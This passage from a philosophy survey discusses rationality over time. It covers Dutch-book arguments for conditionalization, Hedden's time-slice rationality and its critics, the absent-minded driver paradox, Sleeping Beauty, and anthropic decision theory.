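- Bet 2: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0
- Bet 3: 0.65 × (−35) + 0.35 × 65 = 0

The cents make each offer worth taking, but she ends up almost $5 poorer whatever happens. In effect, she pays $75 for a ticket worth $100 if H is true, and she gets her money back if E is false. If E is true, she sells the ticket for $65 and loses $10. Bet 2 only spreads this loss evenly between the two cases.

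Foreseeing the later bet doesn't help her. By today's credences, bet 3 would be worth 0.75 × (−35) + 0.25 × 65 = −$10 if E is true, so she expects her later self to cost her $5 on average. She would pay nearly that much to prevent the later bet, but refusing today's bets wouldn't prevent it and would lose her the cent they bring. The bookie needs to know how she will change her mind. If she were going to move to 0.85, he would have to buy the ticket from her first and sell it back afterwards, and if he couldn't predict her at all, he couldn't be sure of a profit. The argument therefore applies more to someone with a settled plan to violate conditionalization than to someone who occasionally lapses.

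David Christensen replied in 1991 that a bookie can exploit a married couple in the same way. Suppose a wife gives H a credence of 0.75, her husband gives it 0.65, and they share a bank account. She pays the bookie $75 for a ticket worth $100 if H is true, and he sells the bookie an identical ticket for $65. The tickets cancel out, so the couple loses $10 whether or not H is true. Each spouse thought their own price was fair, and nobody would conclude that one of them is irrational or that spouses have a duty to share their credences. If a sure loss doesn't show irrationality in the couple, it is unclear why it should show irrationality in one person at two times.

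A defender of conditionalization can answer that the wife didn't choose her husband's credence, while the agent who bets against herself has planned her own response to E, and it is a bad plan by her present standards. We can measure the error of a credence by the square of its distance from the truth, which counts as 1 if H is true and 0 if it is false. The errors she now expects if E is true are:

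- With a credence of 0.75: 0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.75² = 0.1875
- With a credence of 0.65: 0.75 × 0.35² + 0.25 × 0.65² = 0.1975

She therefore has a reason today to plan on 0.75. But this doesn't show that she makes a mistake tomorrow if she looks at the evidence again and settles on 0.65.

Reflection is harder to defend, because it has clear counterexamples. Hedden describes someone who is going out drinking and expects that, once drunk, she will overestimate her ability to drive home safely. She shouldn't share that confidence now. Someone eating cereal knows that in ten years she will have no idea what she ate this morning, but she shouldn't now doubt that she is eating cereal. A bookie could still exploit each of them with bets like those above, by letting E be the proposition that the person will have the later credence she foresees.

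Christensen took these counterexamples as a reason to distrust the argument for conditionalization too. Rachael Briggs has tried to defend that argument by distinguishing the two sets of bets, but Anna Mahtani disputes the distinction.

One can amend Reflection so that it doesn't apply when a person expects to be irrational or to have lost evidence. Hedden thinks the amended principle is still too narrow, because it covers only a person's own future beliefs. If someone believes that ten years ago she thought she was eating cereal, she should believe that she was eating cereal then. If she hears that a good weather forecaster expects rain, she should expect rain too.

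### Earlier selves as other people

Hedden concludes that a person's other moments have no special authority over what she should believe. He calls his view time-slice rationality, after the term for a person as she is at one moment, and it consists of two claims:

- **Synchronicity.** The attitudes a person ought to have at one time do not directly depend on the attitudes she has at other times.
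- **Impartiality.** In determining what attitudes she ought to have, her beliefs about her own attitudes at other times play the same role as her beliefs about other people's attitudes.

The past can still matter through its effects on her present state of mind, for instance by leaving her with memories.

Hedden's opening example seems to count against his view. Fickle Frank is a physicist who believes at breakfast that quantum mechanics describes many universes. He then switches to the Copenhagen interpretation, then to the de Broglie–Bohm theory, and by teatime he is sure of some other hidden-variable theory, though he has learned nothing new all day. Physicists at a conference in Frankfurt also hold many different views of quantum mechanics. Frank seems irrational and they don't, which suggests that people have to agree with themselves over time but not with each other. Hedden replies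 that the difference lies in their evidence. The physicists have presumably read and seen different things, while Frank's evidence stays the same all day. On Hedden's view, if all the physicists had exactly the same evidence, they would have to agree too.

Hedden's main argument for treating the two cases alike uses a puzzle about personal identity. A woman called Pre steps into a teletransporter in New York, which scans her body, vaporizes it and creates two exact duplicates, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether Pre survives as one of them, as both or as neither. Suppose Lefty immediately learns something relevant to quantum mechanics. Conditionalization makes Pre's old credences binding on Lefty only if Lefty is Pre. Hedden finds it absurd that we must settle a dispute about identity to know what Lefty ought to believe about physics, when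 we already know all her evidence.

One might replace identity in the principle with psychological continuity, which both duplicates have with Pre. Hedden objects that continuity comes in degrees, and nobody has shown how an updating formula could account for them. He also asks why a past thinker's credences should constrain Lefty's just because the two are continuous, since their continuity is no evidence about physics.

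The argument depends on whether the same evidence can permit more than one set of credences. Lefty has Pre's memories, so whoever she is, she has nearly all of Pre's evidence. Pre's old credences can make a further difference only if that evidence permits several sets of credences and something else must determine which one Lefty should use. Someone who thinks evidence can be this permissive won't agree that Lefty's evidence alone determines what she ought to believe.

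Hedden's second argument is that being rational means believing what is sensible given one's perspective, which consists of one's present mental states. He uses a case from Arntzenius. The guardians of Shangri-La toss a fair coin to decide whether a traveller goes there by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by the sea, they replace her memory of the journey with a false memory of the mountains as she arrives. Suppose she goes by the mountains and is certain of her route on the way. Once she arrives, she has a memory that she would have had in either case, so it seems that her credence that she came by the mountains should fall to 0.5. But she has learned nothing new about her route, so if she updates by conditionalization, she will stay certain. Ordinary forgetting has the same structure, as when the person with the cereal bowl no longer remembers her breakfast.

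Some philosophers reply that conditionalization covers only gaining evidence, not losing it. Hedden answers that conditionalization is then only part of a theory of how beliefs should change.

### What would keep beliefs stable?

If nothing requires Frank to agree with his earlier self, something else has to explain what is wrong with him. Hedden's explanation is Uniqueness, the claim that any body of total evidence makes exactly one set of credences rational. He then replaces conditionalization with a rule about a single moment. If P is the one rational prior and E is everything in the agent's present evidence, then

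Cr(H) = P(H given E)

An agent who starts with evidence E₁, learns E₂ and forgets nothing should therefore move from P(H given E₁) to P(H given E₁ and E₂), as conditionalization requires. The two rules give different answers when she loses evidence. The traveller in Shangri-La drops to a credence of 0.5, and the person who has forgotten her breakfast becomes unsure what she ate. Frank's evidence stays the same, so at most one of his four opinions can be the right one to hold.

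The argument depends heavily on Uniqueness, but Hedden offers only what he calls preliminary considerations for it. If several priors were permissible, a person would have to admit that she believes what she does partly because of the prior she happened to start with. Hedden also holds that the same evidence can't support a hypothesis to two different degrees. The usual objection is that reasonable jurors disagree after hearing the same case. Hedden replies that jurors bring different memories and background knowledge, so they don't share all their evidence, and that someone can fall short of ideal rationality without being unreasonable in the everyday sense.

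Nobody has written down the rational prior, and attempts to derive it from a few formal principles have failed. Hedden thinks that less formal standards, such as favouring simple hypotheses and good explanations, would select it. Where these standards conflict, he thinks people should adopt a set of priors instead of picking one. The main argument against such imprecise credences is that they can permit a series of bets that guarantees a loss, but he has already rejected arguments of that kind. For the same reason, he need not worry about the agent in Siniscalchi's urn example who abandons her plan to bet on blue.

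He mentions a fallback for people who reject Uniqueness. They could hold that a person should never be disposed to abandon her present credences without new evidence. This too is a requirement on a single moment. But dispositions don't always manifest, so this requirement would excuse some of Frank's changes of mind.

Hedden replaces Reflection with a principle of deference to experts. An agent regards someone as an expert if she believes that this person is rational and has all her evidence and more. The agent's credence in H, conditional on an expert's having credence n in H, should be n. By this definition, the patient's later self, who has the results, is an expert, and a weather forecaster may be one too. The drinker's later self and the person who has forgotten her breakfast are not experts.

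Two experts can't disagree if she knows each one's credence. Whatever she knows, they know too, so each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows this, and so on. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people in this position who started from the same prior must have the same credence, and under Uniqueness all rational people have the same prior.

When the agent doesn't know what the experts think, Hedden needs stronger assumptions, and one of them can fail. In an example from Timothy Williamson, an agent gives three possibilities, A, B and C, a credence of one third each. If A is true, she will learn only that it is A or C; if B is true, that it is B or C; and if C is true, that it is C. Her later credence in "A or B" will therefore be 1/2 if A or B is true, and 0 if C is true. Deference requires her current credence in "A or B", conditional on her later credence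 being 1/2, to be 1/2. But her later credence will be 1/2 only if A or B is true, so the conditional credence should be 1. The amended version of Reflection fails here too. Hedden claims only that whatever truth there is in Reflection comes from the broader principle.

### Reasoning takes time

Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, accepts that a person's mental states at one moment may settle which attitudes she ought to have at that moment. He denies that attitudes at a moment are all we assess as rational or irrational. Zeno argued that an arrow never moves because there is no instant at which it moves. His mistake was to look for motion in an instant, and reasoning, like motion, takes time. Podgorski proposes norms for mental processes such as reasoning, and he understands these processes as causal patterns of mental states. Applying such norms doesn't require settling whether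 Pre and Lefty are the same person, because the causal links between their mental states are the same either way.

In one of Podgorski's examples, Minnie promises to come to a party. She is a habitual liar, but out of superstition she keeps any promise she makes on the thirteenth of the month. The host knows that today is the thirteenth and starts to reason that she will come. Just as he forms this belief, he forgets the date, so his evidence at that moment supports the belief that she will stay away. Podgorski thinks it is still rational for the host to form the belief that she will come, because doing anything else would have required him to ignore good evidence while he was reasoning.

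In his other example, a thinker in one world reasons from her evidence to a conclusion. In another world, lightning interrupts a thinker halfway through the same reasoning, and a second bolt elsewhere puts another person's brain into exactly the same half-finished state. That person then completes the reasoning. The two worlds contain the same series of mental states, moment by moment, but nobody in the second forms a belief because of her evidence.

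Podgorski also doubts that Uniqueness can explain what is wrong with Frank. If evidence depends on what a person believes or knows, Frank's evidence changes whenever his beliefs do. If evidence consists only of present experiences, it supports very little.

Hedden (2016), in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, finds the examples unconvincing but concedes that there may be requirements on reasoning, provided they derive from requirements on single moments. A pattern of reasoning would then be rational only to the extent that it tends to bring a person's attitudes into line with what she ought to think at each moment. This concession leaves his theory nearly intact, and the remaining dispute is about which kind of norm is more basic.

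The concession also helps Hedden respond to an example in *Reasons without Humans*, Lenman's (2017) review of his book. Lenman imagines Professor Lucky, who forms all her beliefs and makes all her decisions at random. By an enormous fluke, every one of them is exactly what the rational prior and the correct preferences require. Lenman complains that if rationality depends only on having the right beliefs and making the right decisions, she counts as rational. With norms on reasoning, Hedden can at least criticize her method, because random guessing doesn't tend to produce the right beliefs.

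Lenman's other complaints are harder to answer. One is that Hedden's experts are perfectly rational and no real person is, so a principle of deferring to them gives real people no advice. Lenman also finds Hedden's treatment of preferences inconsistent. To show that some preferences are irrational in themselves, Hedden uses Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his pains except those on future Tuesdays. But when Tuesday comes, the man minds the pain as much as anyone. He looks irrational largely because his attitude to the same pain changes, and Hedden elsewhere declines to call this kind of instability irrational.

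Hedden accepts some surprising verdicts in order to hold that what is rational for a person now doesn't depend on her past. Suppose a person's racial bias makes her forget all the evidence against some claim, and she later loses the bias. Hedden holds that her belief in the claim can then be rational, because her remaining evidence supports it and she has no idea why the rest is missing. He compares her to someone who never came across the forgotten evidence.

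Cassell, in *Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians*, raises a technical problem for updating on one's total present evidence. Suppose it seems to an agent on Monday that E and on Tuesday that not-E, and she remembers Monday. Her evidence on Tuesday then includes both E and its negation, and credences conditional on a contradiction are undefined. Hedden could reply that her evidence is only that it seemed to her on Monday that E, or that nothing false can be evidence. Cassell objects that either reply commits Hedden to a particular theory of evidence, although Hedden presents his rule as compatible with almost all of them. This seems a minor drawback, and Cassell allows that many people would happily accept it. Cassell instead lets the agent weigh conflicting evidence by how reliable she now takes each piece to be.

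Meacham had suggested a different substitute for conditionalization, which resembles his second formula for cohesive decision theory. The agent averages over what she now thinks her earlier credences were:

Cr(H) = Σ Cr(her earlier credences were pᵢ) × pᵢ(H given E)

This gives her earlier credences a role without requiring her to remember them correctly. Cassell points out that the formula gives no result if she has no opinion about her earlier credences, which must happen often. It also departs from conditionalization if she is certain about them but wrong.

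Schwarz argued in 2025 that dynamic considerations can lead belief to depart from the evidence. Forgetting suggests how this might happen. Suppose that 90 per cent of a scholar's conclusions are true, but that she soon forgets her reasons for them, and what she remembers of those reasons supports each conclusion only to degree 0.5. If she keeps a credence of 0.9, her average squared error is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. If she goes back to 0.5 each time, it is 0.25. Hedden can reply that her confidence is itself part of her present evidence, since she knows she is usually right. The two views then agree about what she should believe. They disagree only if a habit that serves her well over many occasions leads her to a credence that her total evidence on one occasion, including what she knows about her habits, does not support.

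### Sequences nobody chose

Hedden's thesis, *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012), extends the view to action in a chapter called "Options and Diachronic Tragedy". He calls a sequence of acts tragic if the agent prefers some other possible sequence to it at all times. In a version of a story by Parfit, a Russian nobleman of 20 will inherit $100,000 when he is 60. He is a fervent leftist now but knows he will be an equally fervent rightist by then. He can sign a contract today that will give $50,000 of the inheritance to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to give the other $50,000 to right-wing ones. At each age he prefers to make that age's donation, whether or not he makes the other. But at both ages he would rather make neither donation than both, since the two would cancel out. If he follows his preferences at each age, he gives away the whole inheritance with no net effect.

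The young and the old nobleman are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and so are the two selves of the agent who violates conditionalization. If E is true, each of her selves values the bet on H that she is offered at slightly more than nothing and the one the other self is offered at −$10. Most people think the original prisoners get a bad result although neither is irrational, and Hedden thinks we should say the same about all these cases.

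Hedden reconstructs the opposing argument as follows. A rational person never does what she ought not to do. Someone with tragic preferences can't avoid doing so, because she must either refuse a particular act she ought to perform or complete a sequence of acts she ought not to perform. Her preferences are therefore irrational. Hedden denies that "ought" and "ought not" apply to sequences of acts.

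Hedden bases this on a theory of options. Suppose a hiker could wade across a raging creek but seriously doubts that she can. It would be odd to call her irrational for looking for another crossing. It would also be odd if she ought to cross while a second hiker, who has the same beliefs and desires but is too weak to cross, ought to go home. Hedden concludes that an option must be something the agent can do and believes she can do, and that her options must depend only on her beliefs and desires. Only the decisions she can make at that moment meet all these conditions.

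What the nobleman ought to do at 20 then depends on whether he thinks his decisions will last. If he believes that he can settle both donations now, he should decide to give early and not late, and it would be irrational to sign the contract and leave the later donation undecided. If he believes that his older self will make a new decision, he may sign, and at 60 he may give the rest away.

Hedden accepts that some tragic preferences may be irrational. Someone who prefers apple pie to blueberry, blueberry to cherry and cherry to apple will pay for a series of exchanges that leaves her with the pies she started with. Hedden thinks the money she loses is at most a symptom of irrationality. In his view, her preferences may well be irrational because there can't be more reason to want each pie than the next all the way round the circle.

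This is a good answer to anyone who blames an agent for a sequence of choices. It has less force against people who use dynamic consistency to test a decision rule. Pettigrew, for example, asks whether a theory permits an agent to choose that theory, and that choice is a single decision at one time.

A different question is why some sequences of choices look so foolish if no norm forbids them. In *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, Doody (2019) compares two game shows. In both, a contestant puts a $50 voucher into one of two boxes and then chooses a box to take home. In the first show, box A contains a skiing holiday and box B a beach holiday. She slightly prefers the beach and thinks she probably still will when she chooses, so she puts the voucher in B. Then she changes her mind and takes A. In the second, a die roll has determined which holiday is in which box. The holiday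 she wants has a five-sixths chance of being in B, so she puts the voucher there, but the holiday turns out to be in A, so she takes A.

Both contestants made a reasonable bet and lost $50, but only the first seems to have done something silly. Doody argues that people have a standing desire to tell flattering and plausible stories about themselves. The first contestant could have taken B and looked like someone who knows her own mind. The second could not have told such a story, because everyone saw how the die had landed. On this account, the first contestant made her mistake in the second round, when she passed up the chance to look better and so failed to serve a desire she had at the time.

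Doody takes no side on whether norms over time exist. But if the explanation is right, the feeling that a money-losing sequence of choices must be irrational is weaker evidence for such norms than it seems. One could test the explanation by imagining an agent who cares only about money and not about how she looks. Her losses may seem just as foolish, but Doody replies that we shouldn't fully trust our intuitions about such agents. This reply protects the explanation but makes it harder to test.

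Anthony DiGiovanni uses Hedden's view to argue against dynamic consistency. He treats the woman who plans before seeing into the two transparent boxes and the same woman after seeing into them as two decision-makers with the same values but different evidence. If the first can bind the second to take one box, she should. But merely intending to take one box doesn't bind the second, and in his view it doesn't oblige her either, just as endorsing a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it. Taking one box is the best policy only from the standpoint of someone who doesn't yet know what is in the boxes. Updateless choice requires that standpoint, and so assumes what is in dispute.

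People often carry out earlier intentions, such as going to the gym or keeping a friend's secret. DiGiovanni answers that in those cases inertia or conscience makes the later act attractive in its own right. He finds it hard to imagine working himself up to take one box and then feeling bad about taking both when the money is in plain view.

DiGiovanni also discusses a question from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In the desert, the hitchhiker would gladly rig a bomb to blow off his arm in town unless he paid, so Carlsmith asks why he shouldn't just pay without the bomb. DiGiovanni compares the hitchhiker to a mother who values her son's survival as much as he does. She finds her son safe in town with the driver, who is frail and harmless and demands that she burn $5. Nobody would ask why she doesn't simply burn the money. The comparison is closest if the driver rescued the son only because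 she expected the mother to burn it. People who think the hitchhiker should pay may then say the mother should burn the money, in which case the example won't persuade them.

### Partial to a person, neutral between times

Most people who ask for consistency over time don't ask for the same consistency between people. They think the woman with the toxin should keep to her morning plan, but not that each prisoner should keep to a plan made for both of them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that a position with this structure is hard to defend. His target was the self-interest theory, according to which a person should give equal weight to every part of her own life but has no such reason to give weight to the lives of others.

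Suppose a theory tells a woman to accept an hour of pain today to spare herself two hours next year, but doesn't tell her to do the same for a stranger. Two critics can challenge her, and her reply to either one helps the other. A moralist asks why it should matter whose pain it is. If she replies that a reason for the stranger need not be a reason for her, a critic who cares only about her present wants can say that a reason for her next year need not be a reason for her today. If she answers that it makes no difference when a pain occurs, the moralist can say that it makes no difference who feels it.

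Hedden's view avoids this difficulty because it gives a person's own past no more authority than it gives other people. A defender of the middle position has to find something that links a person's moments to each other but doesn't link separate people. Podgorski's causal processes are a candidate, since one person's reasoning runs through many of her moments and rarely through anyone else's mind. But they don't obviously give a whole life a single standpoint, since reasoning that someone finished years ago may influence what she thinks today less than a conversation she had with a colleague this morning.

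Greene argues against giving the present special standing. Philosophers generally think it irrational to care less about a pain just because it is further in the future, but few object to preferring that a pain be already over. In *Against Time Bias* (2015), Greene and Meghan Sullivan argue that anyone who rejects the first bias should also reject the second and be neutral between all times, including the past.

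Tom Dougherty devised a case, which Hedden retells, that shows what the second bias can cost. A coin toss has decided whether a patient gets four hours of painful surgery on Tuesday and one on Thursday, or three hours on Thursday only. On Wednesday she will forget whether she had surgery. She cares only about future pain and dislikes risk, and she can take one pill on Monday and another on Wednesday:

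| | Surgery on both days | Surgery on Thursday only |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's pill | 29 minutes less on Thursday | 31 minutes more |
| Wednesday's pill | 30 minutes more on Thursday | 30 minutes less |
| Both pills | 1 minute more | 1 minute more |

On Monday she faces either five hours of pain or three, and the first pill narrows that gap but adds a minute of pain on average. By Wednesday she no longer cares about Tuesday's pain, so surgery on both days seems better to her, and the second pill narrows the gap again. She takes both pills and ends up with an extra minute of pain without any benefit. Someone who cared equally about past and future pain would take the first pill but refuse the second, because for them it would widen the gap. Hedden replies that the wasted minute doesn't prove the bias irrational, for the same reason that the nobleman's wasted fortune doesn't prove his politics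 irrational.

This kind of neutrality is about which experiences matter to a person and doesn't settle which evidence she should act on. A woman who cares equally about every moment of her life still prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 when she can see into both boxes. To show that she should leave the $1,000, Greene needs his separate argument that we should judge decision theories by how well their followers do.

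## What if the chooser does not know which moment or place it is in?

A person's choices can also conflict with her plan when she doesn't know which of her choices she is making. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. The highway has two exits that look alike. The first leads to a dangerous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. He is so absent-minded that when he sees an exit, he can't remember whether he has already passed one, so he can't tell which exit it is.

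Any plan he makes in the bar must therefore treat the two exits alike. If he always leaves the highway, he ends up in the dangerous area, and if he always continues, he ends up at the motel. He does better by randomizing afresh at each exit. If he continues with probability *p*, he gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*², so the plan is worth

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

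Tossing a fair coin at each exit is worth 1.25. The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3.

Suppose he adopts this plan and then sees an exit. In three trips he would reach the first exit three times and the second exit twice, on average, so he gives a probability of 0.6 to being at the first. He now looks for the best probability of continuing from here, and assumes that he will use it again if another exit is still to come:

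0.6 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3*p*)

The second term covers the case where he is already at the second exit and gets 4 by leaving or 1 by continuing. The total is highest when *p* is 1/3. He expects 1.8 from switching to 1/3 and 1.6 from staying at 2/3, so he wants to change his plan. But if he had used 1/3 from the start, his expected payoff would have been only 1.

His preferences haven't changed, and he knew in the bar that he would see an exit. Judged from the bar, he mistakenly counts the second exit twice, once when he considers what he will do after passing the first exit, and again when he considers that he may already be at the second. Leaving is the right choice at the second exit, so counting it twice makes leaving look too attractive.

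A chance to bind himself would make the driver worse off. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a reply to their critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) imagine a program that calculates the probability with which the driver should continue, then offers to replace itself with one that uses a different fixed probability at every exit. If the program's answer is 2/3 and the replacement uses 1/3, a driver who thinks he would have declined any earlier offer will accept at the first exit, which lowers the average value of his trips from 4/3 to 1. Binding would have saved Eve from Satan's apple, but this driver binds himself because of a mistaken calculation. Only a driver who continues with probability 4/9 would never want a replacement, and his plan is worth about 1.19.

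### Changing one choice at a time

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency. They argue that a driver at one exit controls only what he does there. He knows that the same reasoning will apply at the other exit, but he can't choose for both at once. He should therefore hold his behaviour at the other exit fixed at 2/3 and compare his two present options:

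- Leave: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6
- Continue: 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

The options are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. No other plan has this property. If he expected to continue at the other exit with a lower probability, continuing now would look better, and if he expected a higher probability, leaving would look better.

The agreement arises because his credences of 0.6 and 0.4 match the 3 to 2 ratio in which he reaches the exits. A slight increase in *p* changes the plan's value through its effects at each exit, weighted by how often he gets there. So when he uses his credences to work out what a single choice would achieve, he is in effect calculating how the plan's value would respond to a small change in *p*, and at the best plan that response is zero.

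Piccione and Rubinstein had considered this solution in their original paper and proved that it works for every problem of this kind, but they doubt that it is the only reasonable way to think. If the driver will face an identical exit in an identical state of mind, it seems odd for him to assume that changing his mind now is no evidence of what he will do then. They ask what "mysterious psychic process" would lead him to believe this. Followers of EDT make a similar objection to CDT in the Prisoner's Dilemma between twins. But the driver who switches to 1/3 isn't a consistent follower of EDT either, since he treats the next exit as under his control and the previous one as settled.

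The solution also needs a random device. Without one, a driver who expects always to continue thinks he is equally likely to be at either exit, so leaving is worth 2 to him and continuing only 1. A driver who expects always to leave must be at the first exit. As *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) explains, under CDT he should continue just this once and take the second exit home, although no plan he can follow would reliably get him there. Whichever option he expects to choose, the other looks better, as it did for the man choosing between Damascus and Aleppo. Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox is strongest in this case, and they see no reason why a definition of rational behaviour should require randomization.

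In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Gilboa proposes to remove the problem by describing it differently. He argues against modelling two successive choices as a single point of decision. He replaces the driver with two agents, either of whom may have to act first, and each takes the other's behaviour as given. If they behave alike, each continues with probability 2/3. But they could also settle on one always leaving and the other always continuing. This would have an expected payoff of 2, because half the time the one who continues comes first and the other then takes them home. No single driver who can't tell the exits apart could achieve that, so treating a person as several agents may change the problem as well as solve it.

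All these solutions assume that seeing an exit tells the driver nothing new. Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, reject that assumption. They divide the journey into two periods and let the driver be uncertain which one he is in. If he sees an exit, he learns that he isn't in the second period and already on the dangerous road. Given that he sees an exit, his expected payoff in their model is

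(4*p* − 3*p*²) ÷ ½(1 + *p*)

This is highest when *p* is about 0.53. Milano and Perea argue that only this answer protects him from a sure loss, and that it is consistent over time. But a driver who follows it averages about 1.28 a trip, slightly less than 4/3. The lower *p* looks better partly because it shrinks the divisor, which leaves out the time he would spend on the dangerous road. A driver who cares about how his trips turn out has little reason to want a smaller divisor.

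### Sleeping Beauty

The driver's credence depends on his own behaviour. Philosophers have paid more attention to Sleeping Beauty, a simpler case in which the agent's credence does not depend on what she does. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday without telling her the day and then put her back to sleep. If the coin landed heads, the experiment ends there. If it landed tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

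Halfers answer ½, because Beauty knew she would wake up, so waking gives her no new information about the coin. Thirders answer ⅓, because she can't tell apart the three awakenings she might be having, one after heads and two after tails. Both answers have awkward consequences. If Beauty then learns that it is Monday, a halfer who updates in the usual way moves to ⅔ for heads, even though the experimenters could toss the coin after Monday's awakening. A thirder moves to ½, but has to explain why Beauty went from ½ to ⅓ just by waking up as expected.

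Bets seem to favour thirders. In a problem with the same structure, Piccione and Rubinstein considered an agent with halfer credences who can win $1.10 if there is only one occasion to bet and lose $1 otherwise. A halfer Beauty would accept this bet at every awakening, winning $1.10 after heads but losing $2 after tails, for an average loss of 45 cents. In 2004, Christopher Hitchcock added a bet on Sunday that makes the loss certain. In round numbers, Beauty bets £15 on tails on Sunday and £10 on heads at each awakening, all at even odds. After heads she loses £15 and wins £10, and after tails she wins £15 and loses £10 twice, so she is £5 poorer either way.

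This argument assumes that Beauty judges each bet by itself. A halfer who follows EDT reasons that if she bets on heads now, she will almost certainly do the same at any other awakening. She therefore values the bet at ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −£5 and refuses it. Rachael Briggs argued in 2010 that followers of CDT should therefore be thirders and followers of EDT should be halfers.

A single offer shows how the two fit together. Suppose that at every awakening Beauty can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. On Sunday, if she wants as much money as possible in total, a policy of buying at price *x* is worth

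½ × 2(1 − *x*) + ½ × (−*x*) = 1 − 1.5*x*

so she would want to buy at any price below £⅔. When she wakes up, the most she is willing to pay depends on both her credence and her decision rule:

| | Credence in heads ½ | Credence in heads ⅓ |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | £½ | £⅔ |
| EDT | £⅔ | £⅘ |

The thirder who follows EDT pays too much because she counts the second awakening twice, once in her credence and once when she treats her choice as evidence about her choice at the other awakening. A bookie can exploit her by reversing the bets. On Sunday he gets her to bet £15 on heads, and at each awakening he offers her a bet that wins £5 after tails and loses £20 after heads. She considers this bet fair because she expects to win it twice after tails, and ⅔ × 10 − ⅓ × 20 = 0. She loses £5 overall whichever way the coin landed.

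Pairing EDT with halfer credences is less secure than the table suggests. In 2015, Vincent Conitzer constructed a variant in which Beauty's awakenings look different to her, but her evidence at one mirrors her evidence at another, so her choice at one still indicates what she does at the other. He found that in this case followers of EDT accept bets that guarantee a loss, whether they are halfers or thirders.

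These arguments can show that a credence and a decision rule work badly together, but not which of the two to change. A halfer who follows CDT could stop losing money by switching to either of the other decision theories. The arguments also assume that Beauty on Monday cares what happens to Beauty's money on Tuesday.

### Deciding without a credence

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, starts from this last assumption. He thinks probability is the wrong tool for Beauty's problem, since the usual ways of giving it meaning don't settle the answer. For example, if she assesses her credence by how often it would be right in the long run, she still has to decide whether to count experiments or awakenings. He instead works out directly what she should do, using only the ordinary probabilities of the coin, her values and the fact that she will make the same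 choice at every awakening.

His main assumption is a form of consistency over time. An agent can commit herself to a future decision, unless her future self will not remember the commitment or will have different preferences. Beauty can therefore commit herself on Sunday, but on Monday she can't commit herself for Tuesday. Her awakened selves then do what was best by Sunday's lights, and the price she should pay for the coupon depends on how she values them:

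- If she adds up what she gains at each awakening, she buys at any price below £⅔, as in the calculation above.
- If she averages over awakenings, buying is worth ½ × (1 − *x*) + ½ × (−*x*) = ½ − *x*, so she buys only below £½.

She behaves like a thirder in one case and a halfer in the other, though her beliefs about the coin are the same in both. If her average also includes other people, the price she will pay depends on how many there are. It is about £0.57 with one other person and approaches £⅔ as the population grows. Armstrong compares this to an old difficulty for halfers, whose credences depend on which observers they count themselves among.

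In another version of the problem, nobody exists on Sunday, and a machine creates one person after heads or two after tails. Because there is no earlier self to make a commitment, Armstrong adds the principle that people facing the same choices, probabilities and results should decide alike, however their situation came about. The people the machine creates should therefore choose as if someone had planned for them. Armstrong supports this by asking whether Beauty would pay to recover her memory of Sunday before deciding about the coupon. It seems she wouldn't, because she would learn nothing relevant from it. Meacham similarly moves from plans an agent has made to plans she would have made.

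Selfish copies want different things, so they need a third principle, which requires agents to decide alike whenever the possible joint decisions are the same and each agent gets the same utility from them. Armstrong admits that a follower of CDT could object that the principle brings in evidential reasoning. He also finds selfishness harder to define than altruism. If each copy cares only about one particular body, which might not have existed after heads, she pays up to £⅔. If she identifies with whoever wakes up after heads, she pays only £½.

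When agents aren't exact copies, Armstrong looks for self-confirming beliefs about how their decisions are connected, meaning beliefs that come true if everyone holds them. Two similar agents who share a belief about whether they will decide alike reason in the same way and so do decide alike, which makes the belief that they will decide alike true and the belief that they will decide differently false. An agent who follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming belief about its connection to anyone who would do the same, and then maximizes expected utility given that belief. Armstrong describes the result as the version of updateless decision theory for such cases.

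He presents this as a practical proposal, not as the ideal theory of choice. He is right to limit the claim, because the consistency assumption already gives Sunday's plan an authority that a follower of CDT or EDT might not accept. His argument does show that two people can disagree about the price of the coupon while agreeing about the coin and about decision theory. They may differ only on whether two small gains after tails are better than one.

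### Could the chooser be the prediction?

The driver and Beauty make the same choice more than once. An agent in Newcomb's problem may too, if the predictor works by simulating her. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) starts from this idea. CDT then recommends that she take one box if she cares about the real agent's money and thinks it likely enough that she is the simulation, as in Demski's treatment of the transparent boxes.

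Less reliable predictors fit the same model. A predictor who is right 75 per cent of the time might toss a coin, simulate the agent after tails and fill the box at random after heads. The agent then chooses once after heads and twice after tails, matching the number of times Beauty wakes. With thirder credences, the agent has a ⅓ chance of being the simulation, so CDT still recommends taking one box.

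Cooper and colleagues ask whether this can work in general. In their setting, an agent picks a policy, which assigns a probability to each act. Various parts of the world depend on her policy, such as predictions or other people who think like her. For each policy she might choose, a dependence function gives the probabilities of what each of these parts will do.

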